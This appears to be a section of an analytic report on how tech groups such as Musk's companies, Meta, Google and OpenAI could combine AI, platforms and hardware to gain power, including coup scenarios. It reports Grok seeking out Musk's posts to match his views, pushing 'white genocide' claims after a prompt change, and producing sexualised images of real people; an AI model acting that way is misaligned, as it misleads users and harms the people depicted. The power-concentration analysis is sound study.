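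### App stores, operating systems and browsers

X and Meta reach most of their users through phones that run Apple's or Google's operating system, and Apple and Google decide which apps their stores carry. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Google and Apple removed Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters, from their stores within about a day of each other. Amazon then stopped hosting it, and Parler was offline for about a month.

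An app removed from a store stays on phones that already have it, and people can usually still use the website. But the company can no longer send updates to those phones or easily gain new mobile users. A government can also make stores remove an app. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American stores in January 2025 to comply with a law against its Chinese ownership, and restored it the next month.

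Musk's services have faced the same threat. Early in 2026, Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images of real people, by one research group's estimate. US lawmakers demanded that Apple and Google remove X and Grok from their app stores, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Grok depends on Google, which competes with xAI in AI models, for its place on Android phones.

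Apple can also hurt an app without removing it. In 2021 it began requiring apps to ask users before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Most people refused. Meta had more users than Apple but could not overrule the change, which it estimated would cost it about $10 billion in advertising revenue in 2022.

In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) calls this kind of power private governance, meaning that a firm's contracts and technical choices set conditions that matter to society and that the people affected can hardly negotiate. Marciniak considers the risk greatest when a service is important and hard to replace, the firm's decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them properly reviewed. App stores fit that description better than X does, because people who dislike X can post elsewhere, while a developer who loses access to both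 Apple's and Google's stores loses nearly every phone user outside China.

Google is in a stronger position because it owns an operating system, a store and the most popular browser. It can also update parts of Android through its store without waiting for the phone's manufacturer. In June 2021, people in Massachusetts found that a state Covid-19 exposure app had appeared on their Android phones. Google explained that the app did nothing unless users switched it on, but many were unhappy that it was there.

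A browser's owner chooses its default search engine and can warn people away from websites. Chrome shows a full-page warning before sites that Google lists as dangerous, and other browsers also use Google's list. In January 2009, someone at Google mistakenly added a single slash to that list, and Google Search labelled almost every website as harmful for around 40 minutes.

Google still needs Apple to reach iPhone users. Court documents show that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, mainly to be the default search engine in Safari. A US judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly through such payments. The next year, the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

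Meta has tried to escape its dependence on phones by making its own devices. Its smart glasses have a camera, microphones and small speakers, so the wearer can ask about whatever is in view and hear an answer. One model, released in 2025, also shows text and images in one lens. Meta's AI might give a single spoken answer on glasses where a phone would show a page of links, which would leave the wearer less chance to compare sources.

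Meta's partner EssilorLuxottica sold more than 7 million pairs of the companies' smart glasses in 2025. That is a lot for a new kind of device, but only about one pair for every 500 people who use Meta's apps each day. The glasses connect to an app on the wearer's phone, so Meta still depends on Apple and Google to reach the people who wear them.

### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Reach and ranking matter for politics only if they affect what people think or do. The largest test of this took place during the 2020 US election, when Meta let university researchers change the feeds of consenting users. The best-known of these studies, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for about three months. More than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part.

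The participants spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, while Facebook users saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Related experiments that hid reshared posts, showed people less from sources that agreed with them, or removed political advertising also had no detectable effect on attitudes.

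These results are certainly evidence that switching to a chronological feed for three months during a heated campaign does little to calm Americans. Many people took the results as evidence for the broader claim that feed algorithms have little political effect.

### Experiments on X

Later studies of X did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues conducted one without the company's help, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; final version in *Science*, November 2025). They recruited X users who installed a browser extension that reordered each participant's feed before it was displayed.

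A language model scored every political post from zero to eight, with one point for each of eight kinds of hostility or antidemocratic attitude, such as support for political violence. Posts with four or more points counted as hostile. After three days of normal use, the extension moved such posts down in some participants' feeds and added them to others' for a week. It did not change the rest of the feeds. The 1,256 people who finished then rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

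Those who saw fewer hostile posts were about 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were about 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to roughly three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero or nearly twice as large. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but these changes did not last until the final survey.

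About three quarters of the participants noticed no effect of the extension on their use of X. This may matter more for the distribution gap than the two degrees, because an owner who reordered feeds this much could expect most users not to notice.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested X's real algorithm, again without the company's help, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the ranked feed or the chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Around a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the study could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

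Switching the algorithm on moved people's views to the right on several topics. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching it off changed none of these views. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

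An extension installed by several hundred participants recorded what each feed contained. News organisations wrote about 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11 per cent in the ranked one, while political activists wrote 22 per cent and 27 per cent respectively. Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the ranked one. The share of liberal posts was nearly the same in both, so the ranked feed was more conservative than the chronological one, though it still had nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones.

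This evidence does not show that Musk ordered the tilt. Gauthier and colleagues note that earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content years before he bought the company. An algorithm optimised for engagement could produce this result without anyone intending it.

Stray and colleagues ran the longest of these experiments, from September 2024 to February 2025. They gave 9,386 users of X, Facebook and Reddit either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives, such as a feed with more posts that appeal to both parties or more news from reliable outlets. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees, but had no measurable effect on support for political violence or on how much people knew about the news.

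The extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media on phones, so such a change could have a larger effect in practice. Time spent on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, and time spent on Facebook fell by about the same amount. An owner could therefore alter the political content of a feed without losing much business.

### Why the results differ

The Meta studies took an algorithm away from people who had often used it for years, which Gauthier and colleagues say may be why the studies found no effect. On X, people who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists it had shown them. A chronological feed contains the accounts its user follows, so people who later switch back still see those activists, and removing the algorithm doesn't undo its earlier effect.

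Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed already differed from the others. They were older, better educated and more interested in news. The result held after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but these users may also differ in ways that no survey recorded, such as how they react to unfamiliar opinions.

The experiments also changed the feed in different ways. A chronological feed alters everything at once. On Facebook, it showed people more political posts but fewer uncivil ones, and some of the effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues built an extension that moved only the posts they suspected of doing harm. Meta had also made emergency changes to its ranking around the 2020 election, so it was ranking the "normal" feed in the Facebook comparison more cautiously than usual.

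The results also depend on what the researchers asked about. Someone who has voted Republican for 30 years is unlikely to change party in seven weeks, but may well change their mind about a court case that is in the news. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* drew the same distinction, saying that priorities can shift while party identity stays the same.

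Small effects can still add up across a large platform. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Researchers estimated that the reminder produced about 340,000 extra votes. That is equal to well under 1 per cent of the people who saw it, but more than enough to decide a close election if all the extra voters had been on one side. Facebook sent the reminder to everybody regardless of party, but it could have chosen to send it only to some users.

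These studies suggest that the owner of a feed can shift opinion on current issues by a few points and perhaps change who votes. Nothing in them suggests that an owner could persuade a country to accept the end of its elections. AI chatbots can also persuade people in conversation, but a lab can do that through its own app without owning a social network.

### When owners stepped in

Musk has reportedly used the ranking system to promote his own posts. In February 2023, one of his posts about the Super Bowl got far fewer views than one by President Biden. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that around 80 engineers then worked through the night and multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. The next day, many users found their feeds full of his posts. When X published its code a few weeks later, outsiders quickly found a label that marked posts as Musk's. The company said it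 used the label only to collect statistics, and removed it.

Two Australian researchers, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, found that views of Musk's posts jumped again in mid-July 2024, more than doubling and rising more than views of other prominent accounts. But a gunman had just tried to kill Trump, and Musk had endorsed Trump the same day. People had an obvious reason to look at Musk's posts, so the jump is weaker evidence than Platformer's account from inside the company.

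Meta's interventions have been more open and have affected more people. The company changed Facebook's ranking in 2018 to favour conversations between friends and reduced political content in 2021. In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that political content would return and that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States.

Meta can reorder the feeds of billions of people, but such changes don't always produce the mix of posts it planned. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) finds a complex relationship between Facebook's big ranking changes and the amount of politics people saw. It concludes that the 2018 change filtered out many unpopular, non-political posts from Pages, the accounts of businesses and public figures.

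The clearest use of a platform against a government was in Australia in February 2021, when Facebook blocked all news there for about a week while parliament debated a law to make platforms pay news publishers. Facebook also took down the pages of some health departments and emergency services, which it called a mistake. It restored the news after the government agreed to amend the law, which then passed. Meta had won concessions from an elected government by withholding a service, but Australians could still read the news on other sites.

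### Grok, South Africa and Musk's opinions

Because Grok answers questions publicly on X, a change to its instructions can reach a very large audience. On May 14, 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, where Musk grew up, in replies to people who had asked about baseball or a cat video. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Under the changed prompt, Grok was supposed to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI promised to publish the prompts, review every edit and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

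xAI didn't name the person responsible, and outsiders cannot check its account. If it is accurate, one employee was able to put a political message into a service with many millions of users. If somebody senior approved the change, the owner's control was simply working as intended. Musk's formal authority over X is therefore only part of the picture, since people with access to the right file can use the platform as well.

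Grok 4, released on July 9, 2025, had a different fault. When asked for its opinion on a subject such as Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. Grok displayed its searches, and users noticed the behavior within about a day. xAI said that the model had no opinion of its own, identified xAI as its maker, and so looked for what xAI or Musk had written in order to match the company's view. The company changed the prompt a few days later.

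That explanation is plausible, and in one respect more worrying than a deliberate instruction. Nobody at xAI needed to tell Grok to agree with Musk. If its searches had not been visible, users might have mistaken its answers for independent judgement.

In both cases outsiders noticed within hours or about a day, because anyone could copy Grok's strange replies and share them. Bias in a feed is much harder to see. Each user gets a different selection, nobody knows what a neutral one would look like, and it takes thousands of volunteers to measure the difference. Researchers collected the data for the study of X's algorithm in the summer of 2023, and *Nature* published the results in February 2026. A company can change its ranking many times in that period.

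The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for restricting researchers' access to public data. French prosecutors want to question Musk about several allegations, including abuse of X's algorithm, but The Star reported in April 2026 that he had ignored a summons.

### The five tests applied to platforms and devices

| Asset | Scale | Command | Authority | Independence | Fitness |
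|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Grok | Partial: large, but a small share of most countries | Passes: a model adapted from Grok ranks the posts | Passes | Partial: needs little staff, exposed to app stores and governments | Partial: attention and some influence on opinion |
| Meta's apps | Passes | Partial: central control, with mostly separate ranking models | Passes | Partial: exposed to app stores and governments | Partial: attention and some influence on opinion |
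| Google's services and Android | Passes | Passes: Gemini already answers many searches | Passes | Partial: own phone system, but exposed to courts and Apple | Partial: also decides which apps and sites people find |
| Meta's glasses | Fails | Partial: Meta's AI answers, but wearers choose when to ask | Partial: EssilorLuxottica helps make them | Fails: they need a phone | Unproven |

Platforms do better on these tests than any of the machines, mainly because they are already software. They also need surprisingly few people to run them. Musk cut Twitter's staff by about four fifths within months of buying it. The service had more faults afterward but kept running.

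Governments remain the main limit on independence. Brazil's Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block X at the end of August 2024, after the company refused to suspend certain accounts and closed its Brazilian office. Starlink, which shares an owner with X, at first said it would not carry out the block, which might have kept X online. The court had already frozen Starlink's Brazilian assets, and Starlink gave in after a few days. Many users moved to rival networks such as Bluesky. X complied with the court's demands and came back in October.

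Meta, Google and, to a lesser extent, X can put almost anything in front of a very large public within a day, so the distribution gap is closed for selling a product or spreading a message. It is less clear that this reach would help someone seize power, because the experiments measured slow changes of opinion in normal times. A coup can succeed by looking inevitable, so false or missing information could do far more damage in the first few hours of a coup than over seven weeks of ordinary politics.

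Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 suggests how hard it is to control every channel. Soldiers made the state broadcaster announce that the armed forces had taken over. President Erdoğan responded in a video call to a news presenter, who held the phone up to a television camera. He urged people to go out into the streets, and mosques and text messages repeated his appeal. The owner of a phone system or a large social network could have obstructed some of these messages, but not those from the mosques.

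## Whether the assets work together and who has the best AI

Elon Musk's companies own cars, satellites, a social network and an AI lab, but the combined holdings matter only if the businesses can work on the same task. The bottleneck argument is also about people whose AI is clearly better than anyone else's, and in late 2026 the two labs with the best public models had no robots, cars or satellites in service.

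### What the businesses could share

Musk's stated reasons for merging SpaceX and Tesla are mostly about AI. According to Condon, he told analysts in October that the companies could gain a lot by developing it together, and he pointed to the chips they plan to make at Terafab and the AI that Tesla's robots need. Condon also lists satellite links for driverless cars and data centres in orbit as possible benefits.

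The case for working together is strong for chips, because the high upfront cost of a design can be spread over more of them. A $500 million design adds $500 to the cost of each chip if the company makes a million, but only $50 if it makes ten million. Tesla already uses closely related onboard computers in its cars and in Optimus. A chip for training Grok in a data centre can draw far more power than one inside a robot, so SpaceX and Tesla would probably share a factory more than a design.

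Money is easier still to share. Starlink's profits can pay for Grok's data centres even if no satellite ever uses Grok.

Data is less interchangeable. Posts on X help Grok follow the news, and Tesla's road recordings help its driving software, but neither can be used to train a robot how hard to grip a glass. Coding data may have been more useful. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reported Musk's statement that xAI had trained the model partly on data from Cursor, the coding tool whose maker SpaceX has agreed to buy. Grok 4.5 was also three times the size of the model then answering users on X, so it is hard to tell how much the data helped.

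SpaceX and Tesla were both testing Grok 4.5 by June 28, ten days before its public release. Companies with the same owner can therefore get a model before their competitors, but ten days is not long, and Tesla got early access without a merger.

Starlink's satellite link could serve as a backup for Tesla's robotaxis, since a car that loses its mobile signal cannot reach a remote assistant. It would not have solved Waymo's main problem in the San Francisco power cut, which was that too many cars sent requests for help at once.

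According to Marciniak, a company that makes a model, builds it into its own software and distributes it has further advantages. It can use what it learns from customers to improve the next version, and it saves the cost of negotiating with other firms. Customers also find it expensive to leave, because they have adapted their data and staff training to one supplier. Alphabet, which puts Gemini into Search and Android, is a better example than the Musk companies.

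### Separate software and the record of mergers

Tesla's cars, Amazon's warehouse robots and SpaceX's satellites all use systems separate from the general models that their owners' labs sell. An owner can order engineers to connect these systems, but the engineers have to find time for it while their managers are trying to ship cars or launch satellites.

Sony is an example of a group whose assets did not work together. By 2001 it made portable music players and laptops and owned one of the largest record companies, so it seemed to have everything it needed to sell digital music. But the record company worried about piracy, and Sony's early digital players could not play ordinary MP3 files. Apple, which owned no record company, introduced the iPod in 2001, signed contracts with the major labels, including Sony's, and opened its music store in 2003.

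Condon notes that large mergers often disappoint. Daimler paid about $36 billion for Chrysler in 1998, hoping the two carmakers would share parts and designs, and gave up most of the business nine years later in a deal worth $7.4 billion. Condon expects a SpaceX-Tesla merger to exceed the current record, Vodafone's takeover of Germany's Mannesmann, which cost $354 billion in today's money. In 2006 Vodafone wrote off more than £20 billion of what it had bought.

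These failures are better evidence about profit than about control. Vodafone's shareholders did badly, but Vodafone got the German phone network and has run it ever since. A merger of SpaceX and Tesla could likewise lose its investors a lot of money and still give Musk more control over Tesla's factories. The Daimler case is better evidence against combining assets, because the engineering itself was hard to share.

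The investment analyst Gene Munster told the Financial Times that there had never been a company like a merged SpaceX and Tesla at any scale (Mathis, 2026, *Elon Musk could consolidate his power in SpaceX-Tesla megamerger*). General Electric is a partial precedent. It made jet engines, power-station turbines and medical scanners, and owned the television network NBC for many years. It finished splitting into three companies in 2024.

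Musk also has a reason to want the merger regardless of how well the businesses fit together. Condon reported that under his Tesla pay plan, many performance targets would automatically count as met after certain kinds of merger, including the targets of a million robots and a million robotaxis in use. Tesla is still far short of both.

### Wei Dai on very large organisations

Past mergers combined businesses run by people, and AI could change that. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) notes in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that in many industries the cost per unit falls as a company grows, because fixed costs such as research are spread over more sales. Monopolies in different industries can also gain by merging, since each can then supply the other at cost. Companies still stop growing at some point, which Dai attributes to the cost of coordinating people rising faster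 than their number. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to agree, and 100 people form 4,950.

Much of this cost exists because people want different things. A manager may hide bad news to protect a bonus, so the company pays someone else to check. If all the workers were copies of one AI that served the chief executive, they could expect honest answers from each other. Dai concludes that such companies could grow far beyond today's limits, and that having one AI run everything might be the most productive way to organise an economy. Some countries might then nationalise their industries and put them all under a single AI.

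Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the argument was quite compelling if human-level AI could be made to follow one person's intentions, but that other difficulties would remain. In Shah's experience, the difficulty in large companies was that the plan was too big and complicated to understand, and copies of an AI would still have to explain such plans to one another. Dai answered that the divisions could work almost as separate companies, while the chief executive looked for the few occasions when coordination was worthwhile.

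Shah objected that divisions which no longer compete with outside firms survive or fail together, so the company loses one way to tell which are badly run. Dai thought separate accounts would still show which divisions were losing money. Shah called this a good point, but had assumed that each division would become a monopoly, so the company would have no outside firm to replace it with. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims are the largest of these costs. Dai was still somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had written that even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

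Shah and Dai also disagreed about whether competition law would stop such a company. Shah expected it to, and worried more about governments that used loyal AI to escape their voters' control. Dai pointed out that the law forbids mergers that reduce competition, and a merger between monopolies in different industries may not reduce it. SpaceX and Tesla are close to that case, since a rocket company and a carmaker hardly compete.

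Dai thought countries that resisted centralisation would fall behind those that allowed it. Shah replied that a less efficient country does not disappear, so no process outside of war weeds it out. Dai conceded, as a warning, that many people in the West once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets based on theory alone.

Dai's argument depends on AI systems throughout the company having the same aims. Shah noted, and Dai agreed, that specialised systems would probably still conflict with one another. The groups of 2026 are much closer to that case, because they run separate systems for separate jobs. Replacing all of those systems with one model would create a new risk for its owner, because every copy would make the same mistakes.

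Loyal AI copies would also make secrets easier to keep. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that an AI system has no unhappy employees for a rival to hire or bribe. Forethought has the same worry about AI labs and armies.

Epoch AI gives a separate reason why size may be an advantage. With twice the computing power, a lab can run twice as many copies of its model and also train a better model, so that each copy gets more done. If each copy became 20 per cent more productive, total output would be 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 times as high, ignoring any fall in prices. This favours the groups with the most chips, whether or not they own cars or satellites.

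### The scarcest input

Even perfect coordination cannot replace something a group doesn't have. Suppose a task needs three inputs in equal amounts: AI planning, communications, and robots that can work for months without breaking. A group has 100 units of planning, 100 of communications and 5 of robots. It can do

tasks = min(100, 100, 5) = 5

Its holdings add up to 205 units, but 95 units of planning and 95 of communications are unused. Doubling the planning to 200 units would not increase output, but adding five units of robots would double it.

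The inputs may partly replace one another. For example, an AI could direct human workers where robots are missing. If ten units of planning could do the job of one unit of robots, the group could manage 13 tasks. These would use 93 units of planning, 13 in the ordinary way and 80 to replace the eight missing units of robots. A fourteenth task would need more planning than the group has, so AI that is good at finding substitutes weakens the limit but doesn't remove it.

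The Musk companies resemble this example when a task requires physical work. They have a capable lab and the largest satellite network, but few durable robots. That shortage doesn't matter for a task that needs only communications, such as keeping supporters in touch during an internet shutdown, because Starlink can handle most of it alone. So the holdings can be strong for one purpose and nearly useless for another, which a single total wouldn't show.

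A competitor may need to rent little to match the group. In the same example, a lab with 100 units of planning and nothing else could also complete five tasks by renting five units of communications and five of robots.

### Which lab has the best model

The widely used Intelligence Index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. On November 17, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 60 points. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day, and it took third place.

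Anthropic leads the ranking but owns none of the robots, vehicles, satellites or social platforms that could close a gap. OpenAI's machines are still in development. Alphabet comes closest to having both a top model and these kinds of assets. Its model is just behind the leaders, and it owns Waymo, Android, Search and YouTube.

On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the top five places, led by Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was next with 50. SpaceX's Grok and Meta's Muse models ranked lower, and none scored above 50, though Muse Wonder had the best result on one of the nine tests.

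SpaceX had been much closer in the summer. Grok scored 61 points in August, two behind Anthropic's best model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). A month later, IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) reported that Musk had postponed Grok 4.7. Training had perhaps penalised long answers so heavily that the model stopped working on hard tasks too soon. Grok 4.8, a much larger model, was about to finish its main round of training.

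| Date in 2026 | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Anthropic (60) | OpenAI (59) | Moonshot, China (57) |
| August 12 | Anthropic (63) | OpenAI and SpaceX, about level (61) | |
| September | Anthropic and OpenAI, level (53) | | Meta (48) |
| October 27 | Anthropic (58) | OpenAI (57) | Google (50) |
| November 17 | Anthropic | OpenAI (62) | Google (60) |

Each row gives each lab's best model. Scores in different rows are not all comparable, because the testers replaced some of the tests. As Sebastian Raschka warns, a change in score can come from the tests as well as the models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 in September and 57 in October.

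The order of the labs is more informative. Within four months, four companies held or shared third place behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among the labs in early September and third by late October. Gemini 4 Carbon then briefly led the index while only selected users had access to it.

Single models rarely stay ahead for long. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A lab can lead for longer than any of its models by releasing new ones, as Anthropic has mostly done since June. But the margin is often thin. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Claude Fable 5's lead had shrunk from four points to one in about five weeks.

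Short leads in AI make it less likely that any company will have the best AI and the right machines at the same time. They also make it more valuable for the leader to own those machines already. With a three-month lead, Anthropic would have very little time to acquire physical assets, whereas Alphabet could start using Waymo's cars and Android immediately.

All these rankings cover models that the public or selected customers can use. The bottleneck argument is about private access, and the rankings cannot rule out that a lab has a better model that it has not released. Forethought considers the danger much greater if one project is far ahead, but still serious if several companies are about level.

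Ranking first on a general index also matters less for some tasks than for others. In a trial version of a test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. Both companies' models could do most of its basic tasks. Labs without a robot fleet can make some of the best robot planners, though the test is much weaker evidence of whether their models could control a fragile robot hand.

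### Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi

Several Chinese companies also combine an AI lab with other businesses. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the rankings from early June, puts Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max sixth and a Xiaomi model ninth, both ahead of the Grok model available then. In September, Artificial Analysis gave Alibaba's Qwen3.8 a score of 40, compared with 53 for the leaders.

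Xiaomi's assets most resemble those of the Musk companies. It makes phones, household appliances and electric cars, writes the software for them, and has shown a humanoid robot. Its founder, Lei Jun, controls most of the votes. Alibaba has online shops, a large cloud business and delivery services. ByteDance has the video app Douyin and the popular Chinese chatbot Doubao, so it is stronger in distribution than in machines.

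The Chinese government limits what the owners of these companies could do alone. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin, after its founder Jack Ma criticised them in public. Ma then largely disappeared from view for months. The companies' assets might add to the state's power more readily than to their founders'. Alibaba has also published the weights of Qwen3.8, the numbers that make up the trained model, so other people can run it and Alibaba gets no private advantage from it.

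### Owning compared with renting and buying

A lab that can rent five units of robots, as in the weakest-link example, may not need to own a robot maker. Ordinary businesses often don't need to own their suppliers, and Apple's music store is a good example. A seizure of power is different because the supplier would have to keep cooperating with something it might well want to stop. The times below are rough.

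| Way to get an asset | Time | Who finds out | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use what the group already owns | Days to months, to repurpose it | The group's own staff | Its managers and engineers, and regulators for some uses |
| Rent it | Weeks to months | The supplier | The supplier, for as long as the rental lasts |
| Form a partnership | Months, then more to build a product | The partner's staff | The partner, at each new stage |
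| Buy a company | Months to more than a year | Usually the public | The sellers and often competition authorities |
| Build it | Years | Suppliers and local officials | Investors, suppliers and permit offices |

The more outsiders a plan needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse or report it. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all n go along with the plan is 0.9ⁿ, which is 59 per cent for five outsiders and 12 per cent for twenty. In practice, people influence each other, since one refusal encourages others and a frightened group may all stay quiet. But each extra supplier still adds people who could say no.

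Having several suppliers offers some protection against losing one, though Marciniak points out that competing AI services may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip maker. A lab that rents from three companies could lose all three services because of one decision by a supplier those companies share.

When a company owns a business instead of buying from it, no outside supplier can refuse an order, but employees still can. Ownership mainly lets the leadership give the order directly, replace a manager who objects, and keep the plan inside one company.

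### OpenAI's attempts to get hardware

OpenAI has tried almost every method in the table. In 2019 its robotics team trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube, but by 2021 OpenAI had closed the team, partly because robot training data was scarce. It later invested in two humanoid robot makers, 1X and Figure. In February 2024 Figure agreed to work with OpenAI on AI for its robots. A year later, Figure said it would use its own models and ended the arrangement, which OpenAI had no right as an investor to prevent.

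In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay about $6.5 billion in shares for io, a device company co-founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design. The deal gave OpenAI experienced hardware engineers within a few months, but the devices are still in development a year and a half later. Even if OpenAI shows its own humanoid robot in 2027 as planned, it will then face the same problems with hands, parts and factories that have delayed Tesla.

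OpenAI has done far better at reaching the public. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, less than three years after its launch. That is more people than used X and Grok combined in a month in early 2026, and OpenAI reached them without inheriting a social network. A popular product can therefore replace a cross-holding as a means of distribution within a few years, though OpenAI still reaches most of those users through phones that run Apple's or Google's software.

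Distribution partnerships have also proved unreliable. Apple added ChatGPT to Siri in 2024, but announced in January 2026 that it would base a new version of Siri on Google's Gemini. OpenAI could still reach users through its own app, but a lab that relied on Siri alone would have been in serious trouble.

Groups with many machines but a weaker lab can rent AI. SpaceX or Meta could pay Anthropic to use Claude to improve robots or satellites, if Anthropic agreed. But Anthropic could see signs of misuse in the requests and cut off the service. Forethought wants labs to make such refusals more dependable by banning help with coups in their standards for model behaviour and their contracts with governments.

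A group could avoid that supervision by running a model with published weights on its own chips, but it would have to use a weaker model. In October, the best models with published weights, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, 26 points behind the leader. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights.
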